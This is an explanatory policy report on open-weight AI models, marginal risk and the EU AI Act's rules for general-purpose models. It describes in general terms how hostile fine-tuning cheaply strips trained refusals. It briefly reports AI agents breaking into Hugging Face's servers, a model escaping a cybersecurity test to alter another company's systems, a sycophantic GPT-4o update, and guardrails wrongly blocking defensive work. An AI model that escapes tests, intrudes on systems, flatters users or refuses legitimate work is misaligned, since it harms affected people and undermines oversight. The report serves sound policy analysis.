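# Managing catastrophic AI risk at the level of the model, and what changes when the weights are public

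## Models, applications and openly released weights

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network trained on enough data to perform many tasks, such as writing software, translating, summarising records and answering questions about chemistry. It is a set of files containing the weights (the numbers that training adjusted) and a description of the architecture (how the calculations that use those numbers are arranged). Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model. An application is a product or service built on a model for a particular use, such as a chatbot for bank customers or a tool that drafts doctors' notes.

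One model can support thousands of applications, so a law can impose duties on the organisation that trained the model, the companies that build and use the applications, or both. When do duties about catastrophic and long-term risk need to apply to the model itself? Once anyone can download the weights, how can such duties work, and what control remains?

### From the developer to the user

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model and keeps the weights on its own servers. A software company pays to use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The company builds an application that uses the model to turn recorded consultations into medical notes. A hospital buys the application, and a doctor uses it.

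The developer can see and change the most. It chose the training data, holds the weights, and can log every request that reaches its servers. It can retrain the model overnight or close the software company's account. But it knows little about how the model is being used, because a request to summarise a conversation about blood pressure reveals little about the hospital it came from. The software company writes the instructions that accompany each request and decides what appears on the screen, but it has no direct access to the weights. Some developers sell fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, but this runs on the developer's machines and on its terms. The hospital, the deployer in this chain, decides which staff use the tool and whether somebody checks each note, while the doctor sees only the text.

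*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a hidden procedure that may include pre-processing, one or more language models and post-processing, with only the final output visible. Even an expert who sees only that output could not tell what produced it.

Now suppose the developer publishes the weights. The software company copies the files to its own computers and can then retrain the model, remove parts of it or merge it with another. Its requests no longer pass through the developer's servers, so the developer may see little more than a download count.

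New parties also enter the chain. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, lists four groups in it: the providers who train models, the adapters who fine-tune them, the hosting services that distribute them and the developers who build applications. Adapters often publish their altered versions, called derivatives, which other adapters then alter again. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that these chains often cross several jurisdictions, that a single participant can slip harmful behaviour into the model, and that it is then hard to establish who is accountable.

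The EU AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, its term for what this report calls applications. A model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. According to European Commission guidance, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has an interface. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) examines existing definitions because the terms remain unsettled even though laws give model providers and system providers different obligations. The boundary can also be hard to see in practice, because a user cannot tell whether a refusal to answer a dangerous question comes from the weights or from a separate filter.

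### Safeguards inside the model and around it

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis prepared with help from more than 100 experts, distinguishes safeguards that developers build into a model's parameters from those that operate while the model is running. To build safeguards in, developers can leave hazardous material out of the training data, or train the model on human ratings to make it more likely to refuse harmful requests. They can also apply "unlearning", further training that tries to suppress knowledge the model already has.

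The other kind of safeguard sits around the model. Suppose a customer of a closed service asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The company may already have checked the customer's identity. One filter screens the question, the model's training favours a refusal, and a second filter screens the output. Staff can read the logs later and close the account. Controls roughly like these let Anthropic, the developer of the closed Claude models, act when it found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

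A stranger who runs a downloaded copy faces much less of this.

| Safeguard | On the developer's service | On a stranger's downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous material left out of training | Applies | Remains, but the user can supply the missing material |
| Trained refusals, unlearning | Apply | Remain until somebody retrains or edits the weights |
| Filters on questions and answers | The developer runs them | Work only if the user leaves them on |
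| Account checks and monitoring | The developer runs them | Absent on a private machine; a hosting company may run its own |
| Corrections | Reach every user | Reach those who choose to install them |
| Withdrawal | Ends access | Can stop downloads from cooperating platforms; existing copies still work |

Developers can publish filters alongside a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.ai, notes that such filters prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated users. More sophisticated users can switch them off, so the risk that remains after release depends largely on whether the model's safety training survives further training. So far it mostly has not. Casper and colleagues report that, in independent tests, the most resistant training-based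 defences had withstood several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Keeping a model closed does not guarantee that it is safe. People still get past the safeguards on closed services, and fine-tuning through a developer's own service can weaken trained refusals. Thieves could also take the weights and have their own copy of a model that its developer never meant to publish. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, but they doubted that current security would stop the most capable attackers.

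### Five properties, with benefits and risks attached

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) identifies five properties that set open-weight models apart: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to run the model locally, the developer's inability to withdraw the model, and the developer's inability to monitor its use. Several of the paper's contributors worked at organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta and Hugging Face, but critics of open release accept much the same list. The two sides disagree about how much each property matters, because each brings both benefits and risks.

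Broader access means that the weights are in effect available to the public. A developer can restrict who may download them, but such restrictions are hard to enforce, as Meta's release of its first LLaMA model showed in March 2023. The gain for small organisations is large. Training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of work by graphics processors, which Kapoor and colleagues priced at about $6 million at the rental rates of February 2024, and leading models now cost hundreds of millions. A firm that starts from published weights avoids that bill and can compete with the firms that paid it. (The suppliers of chips and computing, an even more concentrated market, lose nothing.)

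The largest open models need expensive hardware and skilled staff, which still limits access in practice. Tse and colleagues conclude that these models are mainly open to misuse by well-resourced groups. But they add that one such group can strip the safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users then need none of that skill.

The benefits and risks of the second property, customisability, are the hardest to separate. Fine-tuning a model for a neglected language is the same operation as fine-tuning it to stop refusing requests, with different training examples. Kapoor and colleagues also see a political benefit in customisability, because it lets people other than the developer decide what a model may say. Some research depends on customisability too. For example, one group needed models without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech.

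Kapoor and colleagues also expected customisation to make applications more varied, so that a single flaw would not make them all fail at once. Tse and colleagues describe the opposite outcome, in which a large share of applications are built on a few open models and inherit their flaws, and nobody can push a repair to every copy. Which outcome occurs depends on how many base models people use and how much they alter them, not on openness itself.

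Running a model locally lets a hospital use it without sending patient records to another company, but it also means that no outsider sees a request to plan an attack. Some monitoring is still possible, because many people run open models on rented machines. A general cloud company may not know which model a customer runs, but Kapoor and colleagues observe that a dedicated model-hosting service does know, and could cooperate with the developer on some form of monitoring.

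Defenders also benefit from running models locally. CBS News reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the guardrails on advanced closed models had blocked its attempts to reverse-engineer the attack. The guardrails had misclassified this defensive work as an attack. This is one case, but it shows a drawback of relying on another company's software to distinguish legitimate from harmful use.

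Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases to show that a developer can withdraw a closed model but not an open-weight one. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. But this permanence is useful to scientists, because closed developers regularly retire old models, and nobody can then repeat an experiment that relied on one.

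### Open weights and open source

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the term more strictly. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. So that people can do this, the developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold training data that it cannot share.

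Most published models are not fully open source. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have licence restrictions and were released without training code, so Bengio and colleagues class them as open-weight only.

The distinction matters more for the benefits than for the risks. Checking whether a model's bias came from its training data, or whether test questions leaked into that data, requires the data itself, but removing the model's refusals requires only the weights. A stricter licence would not help much, because terms that forbid harmful use are difficult to enforce against someone who already has the files. A licence that meets the open-source definition could not include such terms, since it must allow use for any purpose.

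### Catastrophic, long-term and marginal risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as mass casualties from a biological or cyber attack. Each law sets its own threshold. Long-term risk is the risk of harm that arises or continues well after a model's release, including harm that nobody could have caused with the model at first. The weights do not change, but computing gets cheaper, fine-tuning methods improve, and programmers connect old models to new tools. Casper and colleagues note that modest fine-tuning and longer chains of reasoning have already raised models' abilities well above those advertised. A test before release therefore measures what people can do with the weights at that time, but people can keep copies indefinitely.

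The continued availability of an old model matters less as defences improve, and an attacker in 2031 will have little reason to use a model from 2026 if a better one is free. It matters most where the old model is already good enough for the harm in question, or where its successors have safeguards that it lacks. Kapoor and colleagues made the second point about image generators, arguing that people will keep misusing the ones already released even if future models have robust safeguards.

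Most of the evidence on open weights concerns deliberate misuse. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control, in which AI systems operate beyond anyone's ability to stop them, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The risk of misuse alone makes open weights an international matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats managing this risk as a shared interest of all countries, because risks cross borders irreversibly once weights are released.

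The usual view is that only the marginal risk should count against a particular release, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 1.0 per cent with the tools already available, and that publishing a new model's weights would raise it to 1.2 per cent. The marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. If such an attack would kill 100,000 people, this small increase amounts to 200 additional expected deaths a year.

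The marginal risk of a release depends on the baseline. Suppose that offering the same model only through a monitored service would have raised the chance from 1.0 to 1.05 per cent. Then opening the weights accounts for 0.15 of the 0.2 points, and making the model available at all accounts for the other 0.05. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, the marginal risk of the second release is close to zero, and each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little risk given the other's. Small additions also accumulate: five successive releases that each add 0.2 points raise the yearly chance from 1.0 to 2.0 per cent, even though each increase looks minor compared with the risk just before it. Bengio and colleagues raise this objection to judging releases one at a time.

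Kapoor and colleagues turned the concept into a procedure. An assessor names the threat and the likely attacker, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions. When they checked seven published misuse studies against this list, six were incomplete. Those studies could not show on their own that open models had made society less safe, though they were not necessarily wrong. In their own trial of the method, Kapoor and colleagues found low added risk from automated searches for software flaws. They found considerable added risk from sexual images of real people made without consent, and saw no easy defence.

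Those verdicts date from February 2024, and the reassuring one now looks weaker. It explicitly assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. The same paper cited two studies in which language models gave would-be biological attackers no significant advantage over an internet search. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could no longer rule out meaningful help to novices. The method has held up better than its first results because it requires assessors to write down the assumptions that later events can overturn. Kapoor and colleagues concede that the method cannot capture threats nobody has thought of and offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release.

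## Why the EU added rules for models to a law about uses

In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a law that regulated artificial intelligence by its use. The proposal's *Explanatory Memorandum* sorts these uses into three levels of risk: unacceptable, high, and low or minimal. The proposal banned uses with an unacceptable risk, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Makers of high-risk systems could sell them only after meeting requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Most other systems faced at most a duty to tell people they were dealing with AI.

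Whether a system was high-risk depended on its intended purpose, a test that the Commission took from existing product safety law. Software for ranking job applicants would face the full set of requirements, while software that used the same technique to rank holiday photographs would face almost none. The Commission wanted to intervene only in "concrete situations where there is a justified cause for concern", and the test suited products made for a known purpose.

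The developer of a general-purpose model does not know how it will be used. Lawmakers spent the next two and a half years working out how the law should deal with this.

### No intended purpose, or every purpose

To become law, the proposal needed the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the member states. The states take turns holding the Council's presidency for six months each, and the state holding it drafts the Council's compromises.

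Slovenia, which held the presidency in late 2021, applied the purpose test literally. Its draft, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), specified that general-purpose AI (GPAI) has no intended purpose as the law defines the term. A developer could therefore put such a system on the market without any obligations under the Act. If a small company then turned the system into a tool for ranking applicants, that company would have to meet all the obligations itself, including answering questions about training data it had never seen.

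France reversed this in May 2022. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records that the new draft covered general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems" and gave their providers some of the duties. The Council of the EU (2022) cited in the draft's preamble the complex chain of companies behind an AI product and the need to clarify each company's role.

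This draft had the opposite fault. Its test, read literally, covered nearly every general-purpose system, because people can use such a system for almost anything, including hiring. Microsoft (2023) complained that the Council's version would in effect classify every system without a specific purpose as high-risk in advance. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' organisations, objected that broad rules on general-purpose AI contradicted the law's risk-based approach. Both spoke for companies that would bear the cost, but the problem was real, because a purpose test makes either none or practically all general-purpose systems high-risk.

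Parliament attached the duties to the model instead. In June 2023 it adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023). The text had a separate article on foundation models, Parliament's name for roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. It defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks, according to Inside Privacy. The duties would apply to developers before anyone built the model into a product. Members of Parliament cited the models' "growing importance to many downstream applications and systems", as Pinsent Masons' *MEPs' EU AI Act proposals focus on 'foundation models'* reports. CMS Law-Now's *AI Act* (2023) gives another reason, the potential impact of a lack of control.

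Parliament recognized that developers' knowledge has limits. One of its amendments, in the official text on EUR-Lex, describes deployers as "best placed to understand how the high-risk AI system will be used concretely".

### The paper of November 2023

By the autumn of 2023 Spain held the presidency and was working towards a graded approach with extra duties for the most powerful models. Brussels Signal (2023) reported that France, Germany and Italy pressed for a different approach, and that officials from Parliament walked out of the talks in protest. On 18 November the three governments circulated a non-paper, an informal document that states use to propose a position.

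Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) argues that the inherent risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology". It accepts rules for general-purpose systems but proposes "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct for foundation models. Each developer would have to publish a model card with information such as the number of parameters, the intended use, the known limitations, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming (attempts by testers to make the model misbehave). A governance body could check the cards. Nobody would face sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them later if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches. The paper also opposes any two-tier system with stricter rules for some models.

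The card was the mandatory part of this scheme, but a developer could describe a danger in it without having to reduce that danger. A developer that found its model useful to weapon-makers would have met the requirement by reporting this accurately. The paper also called for the codes to secure foundation models against abuse. So even the governments that wanted to regulate applications left some safety work to the developer, and they differed from Parliament mainly over whether the law should require it.

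Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called the paper a U-turn and judged that a graded compromise was becoming less likely. France had only partly reversed its position, since its 2022 draft had also regulated systems and considered their possible uses. A few days earlier, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, had said he did not want to leave foundation models out of the text and delegate the matter.

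Ten days after the non-paper, the presidency sent member states a compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The presidency observed that Council and Parliament had regulated different parts of the chain out of the same concerns. Its compromise kept the rules on uses and added duties for general-purpose models, with further duties for models that posed a systemic risk. A model would be presumed to have very advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and a large reach if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. France, Germany and Italy still did not support the presidency's approach as ambassadors prepared to meet on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

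A further draft, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), followed on 6 December. It lowered the computing threshold to 10^25 operations and removed the count of business users. It also limited the duty to evaluate models to developers whose models posed a systemic risk, and added a duty for them to carry out adversarial testing. Negotiators reached a political agreement two days later, and the Act entered into force in August 2024 with this structure.

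The three governments lost on the main points, because the duties are binding and there are two tiers, but they gained something on the others. Developers may follow a code of practice to show that they comply, so industry still helps write the detail. The model card became technical documentation, and a footnote in the December draft proposes mentioning model cards by name. The Act also lets the Commission fine model developers, but only from a year after the duties began to apply.

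### The argument for duties on the developer

The drafts give reasons in fragments. Put together, and with open weights in mind, they amount to an argument with five premises:

1. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so a law about uses cannot classify it.
2. Only the developer has the training data, the computing power and the means to change the weights.
3. One correction by the developer replaces thousands by the companies downstream.
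4. A person who intends harm is not a deployer who complies with rules.
5. Nobody can undo the release of weights.

Slovenia and Parliament both accepted that general-purpose AI has no single use, but Slovenia's draft left general-purpose systems out of the law, while Parliament wrote duties for models. A law organised by purpose will miss a model that has no single use. This matters only if the model enables harm that the rules on applications will also miss.

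Before release, only the developer can change a model's weights. Publishing them lets anyone change them, but the developer still knows how it made the model. Companies that build on the model need some of that knowledge to meet their own obligations, so the December draft requires developers to give them documentation on the model's capabilities and limits. The developer's control over the weights justifies duties about what is in them, but because the developer sees so little of later uses, that control is a poor reason to hold it responsible for everything that happens afterwards.

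To illustrate the saving from a single correction, suppose that 5,000 companies build on one model, and that a proper test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon costs €200,000. If every company runs the test, they spend €1 billion in total to answer the same question. If only the developer runs it, the total is €200,000. Few of the companies employ anyone who could run the test anyway. The saving is smaller when the answer depends on how the model is used, as it does for bias in hiring.

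According to an article in Fortune (2026), a test before release is unlikely to give a lasting answer to any question of this kind. Regulators would have to foresee every harmful task, tool and setting, and a system may later use a tool that did not exist when they certified it. The article favors continuous evaluation in real use, but that requires somebody to watch the system at work, and nobody does so when it runs on a private computer. The possibility of new tools is still a reason for a developer about to publish weights to test the model with the best tools available and leave a margin for better ones.

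Criminal law already covers people who intend harm, and the threat of prison deters some of them. It has less effect on people who expect to die in the attack or think nobody will trace it to them. Police can stop a plot before it is carried out if they hear of it. But punishment after a catastrophic attack comes too late to matter much, and no defendant could compensate the victims.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, which matters only if the model is dangerous. A developer with doubts about a model's safety therefore has a reason to wait. If it waits three months and finds nothing wrong, it can still publish, but if it publishes first and finds a serious danger three months later, it can do very little. The drawback of waiting is that researchers and small companies lose three months of use.

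These premises support duties of different strength. There are good reasons to make developers test and document any widely used model, open or closed: the model has no fixed purpose, the developer knows how it was built, and testing it once saves others from repeating the work. To justify holding back a release, one must also show that malicious people could use the model, that it could not be recalled, and that this particular model would add substantially to what people can already do. The December draft makes a similar division. It requires documentation from all developers but exempts most open models from much of this, unless they pose systemic risk.

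### Five thousand applications and one private copy

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a capable model, and 5,000 companies build applications on it, all obeying the law. When testers ask each application how to make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily, it refuses to answer. But one person downloads the weights and retrains the model to remove the refusals, which takes an afternoon and perhaps fifty dollars. The retrained copy, running on a computer at home, answers the same question.

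Of the 5,001 versions, 5,000 refuse, or 99.98 per cent. That would be an excellent result if the problem were biased hiring, because the one bad tool would harm only the people who applied to one firm. For catastrophic risk the percentage is useless, because the person will always choose the version that answers.

| Duty | Effect on this person before an attack |
|---|---|
| Application makers assess and control risks | None, because the person uses none of the 5,000 applications |
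| Deployers follow instructions and monitor use | None: the Act exempts personal, non-professional use, and an attacker would ignore the duty |
| Everyone obeys criminal law on weapons and violence | May deter; police can step in if they learn of the plan |
| Companies that rent out computers watch for misuse | Can catch activity on their machines, but not at home |
| Sellers of DNA and laboratory supplies check their customers | Can block a later, physical step |
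| The developer trains the model to refuse | Costs the person an afternoon |
| The developer leaves hazardous material out of training | May leave the copy less able to help, unless the person supplies the material |
| The developer tests before release and withholds a model that is too dangerous | Can keep the copy from existing, if the tests reveal the danger |
| The developer reports incidents and issues corrections | None on a copy that the person already has |

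Duties on the developer therefore affect this person only if the developer fulfils them before the download and does more than train the model to refuse. Even then, the duties achieve little if another developer has published an equally capable model. Checks by DNA sellers are valuable because they work whichever model the person used, but they depend on the seller recognising a dangerous order, and they do not protect against a cyberattack.

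The December draft requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". It does not specify when mitigation requires keeping the weights private, which is the decision that matters most for the person in the example.

### The case for regulating uses

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, who led the work on marginal risk, and Arvind Narayanan wrote the best-known objection to addressing safety at the level of the model. Their 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI safety is not a model property*, is mainly about misuse. It argues that whether an output is harmful usually depends on facts the model does not have. For example, the text of a phishing email can be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to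 write any emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in biology. Information about pathogens is already on the internet, and the hard parts are getting the materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most of the questions an attacker would ask concern ordinary bioengineering. A propagandist does not need a model that will lie, because true but misleading stories do more damage on social media. The essay cites research that found such stories added fifty times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers who try to build safety into the model will fail to stop determined attackers and will turn away honest users. They would put the main defences where attackers use the output, which is where email scanners and lists of blocked addresses already work.

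Narayanan and Kapoor are right about refusals that depend on guessing what a user intends. But some measures apply to every user and need no such guess, such as leaving detailed work on enhancing pathogens out of the training data or not publishing the weights. These measures also hinder legitimate researchers, and how much depends on how narrowly the developer can define the hazard. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of tradeoff in a note on nonconsensual sexual images, where they write that a model has no information about consent and that many developers still reasonably refuse to generate any nudity. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a direct reply, argues that some interventions belong at the model and others at the system or the place of use. That is correct, but it does not settle which interventions belong where.

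The essay also gives developers' critics an argument for legal duties. It proposes using red-teaming for early warning, for instance that AI can now automate a whole cyberattack from the first email to the theft of data. It says developers have little reason to look hard for such abilities, because once they find one they must either hold the model back or admit that they are releasing something dangerous. It therefore recommends that outsiders with better incentives lead the tests. A voluntary system is unlikely to produce enough testing of that kind. The early warning has already partly arrived. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) recounts that in 2026 Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a cybersecurity test through a misconfiguration and altered another company's internal systems.

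A second group of critics compares models with ordinary tools. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, protested in November 2023 that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage", in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. Mensch argued that although criminals write malware in the C programming language, governments don't regulate the language; they ban the malware and strengthen the networks. Willison (2024) also quotes the researcher Jeremy Howard, who makes the same point about web browsers, calculators and word processors. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault (2025) adds that no single law governs how people build computers, but the law punishes anyone who uses one to commit a crime.

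Comparing AI models to programming languages is fair for most uses, but the comparison is weaker for catastrophic harm, because governments do control some general-purpose goods at the source. The EU, for example, restricts the sale of ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, because a few people make bombs with it. Such rules make sense when one misuse can kill many people and punishing the culprit afterwards cannot undo the harm. Unlike a programming language, a model may also supply knowledge that its user lacks, such as chemistry.

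How much a model contributes to harm is an empirical question, and some critics say their view depends on the answer. Interconnects' *A post-training approach to AI regulation with Model Specs*, written during the American debates of 2024, favours regulating applications until there is more evidence that models are "meaningfully shifting something like bio-risk or cybersecurity". There is now considerable evidence for cybersecurity but less for biology, because a company that cannot rule out that its model meaningfully helps novices has not shown that it does.

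Some fear the rules would hurt innovation because only large companies could afford to comply. Howard expects that if the makers of general tools are liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will make such tools. The three governments feared that administrative burdens would hold back European developers. The December draft partly addresses these concerns by applying the heavier duties only to the most capable models, which already cost a great deal to train. Under the draft, documentation from the developer also spares small companies that build on a model some of the work they would have to do if the law regulated only uses.

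But a rule for "the most capable models" needs a threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that policymakers settled on 10^26 operations "rather arbitrarily". The negotiators changed the threshold by a factor of ten in eight days, which suggests that they did not base it on a careful measurement of danger. The draft reduces the problem by letting a developer argue that its model is an exception and the Commission change the figure. Carnegie Endowment (2025) would avoid the threshold by regulating large AI companies instead of their models or uses.

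Rules on models can also restrict speech. The December draft counts "the dissemination of illegal, false, discriminatory, or otherwise harmful content" among systemic risks. A cautious developer could train its model to avoid lawful but controversial subjects, which would affect every application built on it. The best protection is to limit the systemic risks to a short list of physical and technical dangers. Regulating uses can restrict liberty too. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who fears that regulators would have to check what everyone does with everything, leading to universal surveillance. The article calls this a serious misunderstanding, and it surely is for banks and hospitals, because inspectors can visit them. But Mowshowitz has a point about copies of a model that people run privately, because enforcing a rule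 about use in advance would require someone to monitor their home computers.

Critics also doubt that anyone can enforce rules on open models. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who expects a national ban to stop only law-abiding companies and researchers while bad actors abroad download the weights. MacCarthy replies that most people get models from a few hosting platforms and cloud companies, which a ban can cover, and that governments outlaw guns and stolen credit cards without expecting perfect compliance. His comparison shows that a ban would reduce casual access, but it is less reassuring when one successful download may be enough to cause a catastrophe. He also concedes that a ban can't cover companies and servers in other countries without international cooperation. These difficulties are a reason to act before release, when the authorities deal with one known developer rather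 than an unknown number of copies.

### Which risks applications can manage

Application-level duties handle the risk of biased hiring well. Inspectors can find the employer and examine the tool, rejected applicants can complain, and a court can order compensation. The bias also depends on the job, who applies and how managers use the ranking, so testing the model alone would miss much of it. Documentation from the developer helps, but the employer and the toolmaker have to prevent most of the bias themselves. Application-level duties also work well for errors in medical notes, which a hospital can catch by having doctors check them.

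In the pathogen example, by contrast, the person who would cause the harm runs no application that authorities can find, and nobody can undo the harm. Where both are true, rules on applications come too late or apply to the wrong people, and the developer's decisions before release are among the few remaining chances to prevent the harm.

Many risks meet only one of these conditions. Phishing gangs ignore regulations just as terrorists do, but each theft is limited, and banks and email providers can improve their defences week by week. Attacks on software in hospitals or power stations are harder to classify. Defenders can repair flaws once they know about them, and open models help them search for flaws. But if attackers can find and exploit flaws faster than operators install repairs, delaying a model's release by a few months gives operators time, though it doesn't prevent any attacks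 permanently.

The EU did not sort the risks in this way. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* lists chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves as systemic risks, and states that the potential to remove guardrails affects the size of such risks. It also lists harmful bias, discrimination and disinformation. Developers of the largest models therefore have to assess some harms before anyone has used the model, although an employer or a social media company will later be able to see those harms much more clearly.

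## What the EU requires of an open-weight model with systemic risk

Suppose a company in Lyon plans to train a language model with 6 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that make up training, and then publish the weights. The AI Act as adopted kept the two tiers that negotiators agreed on in December 2023, and each has a compute threshold. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Lyon model's training would take 600 times the lower threshold and six times the higher one.

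The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself, in Article 51. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk applications to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The package did not change Article 51, according to the marked-up consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The article also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. As of July 2026, the threshold was still the number from the 2023 negotiations.

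### Notice before release

Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of when "it becomes known that it will be met". If the Lyon company trains at a rate of 10^24 FLOP a day, it passes the threshold on the tenth day of sixty. But a company that has reserved sixty days of computing time knows this before it starts, so its two weeks are probably already running on the first day. The Commission should therefore hear of the model well before anyone can download it, but the Act does not require the company to get a licence before release.

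If a developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative. It can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This allows it to include models that a count of operations would miss, such as a small model that has learned a great deal from the outputs of a much larger one.

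The company can contest the classification in its notice. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when the Commission tells the company. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a company that delays its safety work while it argues is taking a risk.

Rebutting the presumption of systemic risk depends on how a model compares with the most advanced models, open or closed. That an equally capable model is already public, so that a new open-weight release adds little, is therefore weak grounds for rebuttal. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) summarises the rule as requiring a demonstration "based on the model's capabilities". The Commission's explanation also mentions that a model may lack systemic risk "for other reasons",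 which leaves a little room for the argument. A developer whose model is well behind the leading ones has a better case, and more models trained with just over 10^25 FLOP will be in that position as the leading models improve.

### What an open-source licence saves

Article 53 sets duties for the developer of every general-purpose model. The developer must keep technical documentation of the model's architecture, training process, data, computing and energy use for the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules. The developer must also give separate documentation to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 54 requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

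Open-weight models with systemic risk do not qualify for the EU's open-source exemption. The exemption frees developers of other models from some of these obligations if they publish the model under a free and open-source licence. The licence must allow access, use, modification and distribution without monetisation, and the weights, architecture and usage information must be public.

| Duty | Free licence, no systemic risk | Restrictive licence, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, any licence |
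|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Exempt | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for companies downstream | Exempt | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The Commission justifies the exemption partly by the transparency that open models already provide. This is a fair reason for small models, since anybody with the weights can measure what a model does, and the companies building on it can look up its architecture. But nobody can learn from the weights which dangerous abilities the developer tested for, how hard its testers tried, or what it found and decided to accept, and a regulator needs these facts most when a model may help with a large attack.

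Losing the exemption adds little work for the Lyon company, because it already has nearly all the information it must write down. The duties in Article 55 take much more work. The company must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also document and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it against theft and other cyber threats.

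### Before and after the download

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published on 10 July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, and a developer may comply by other means if it can persuade the Commission that they are adequate. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

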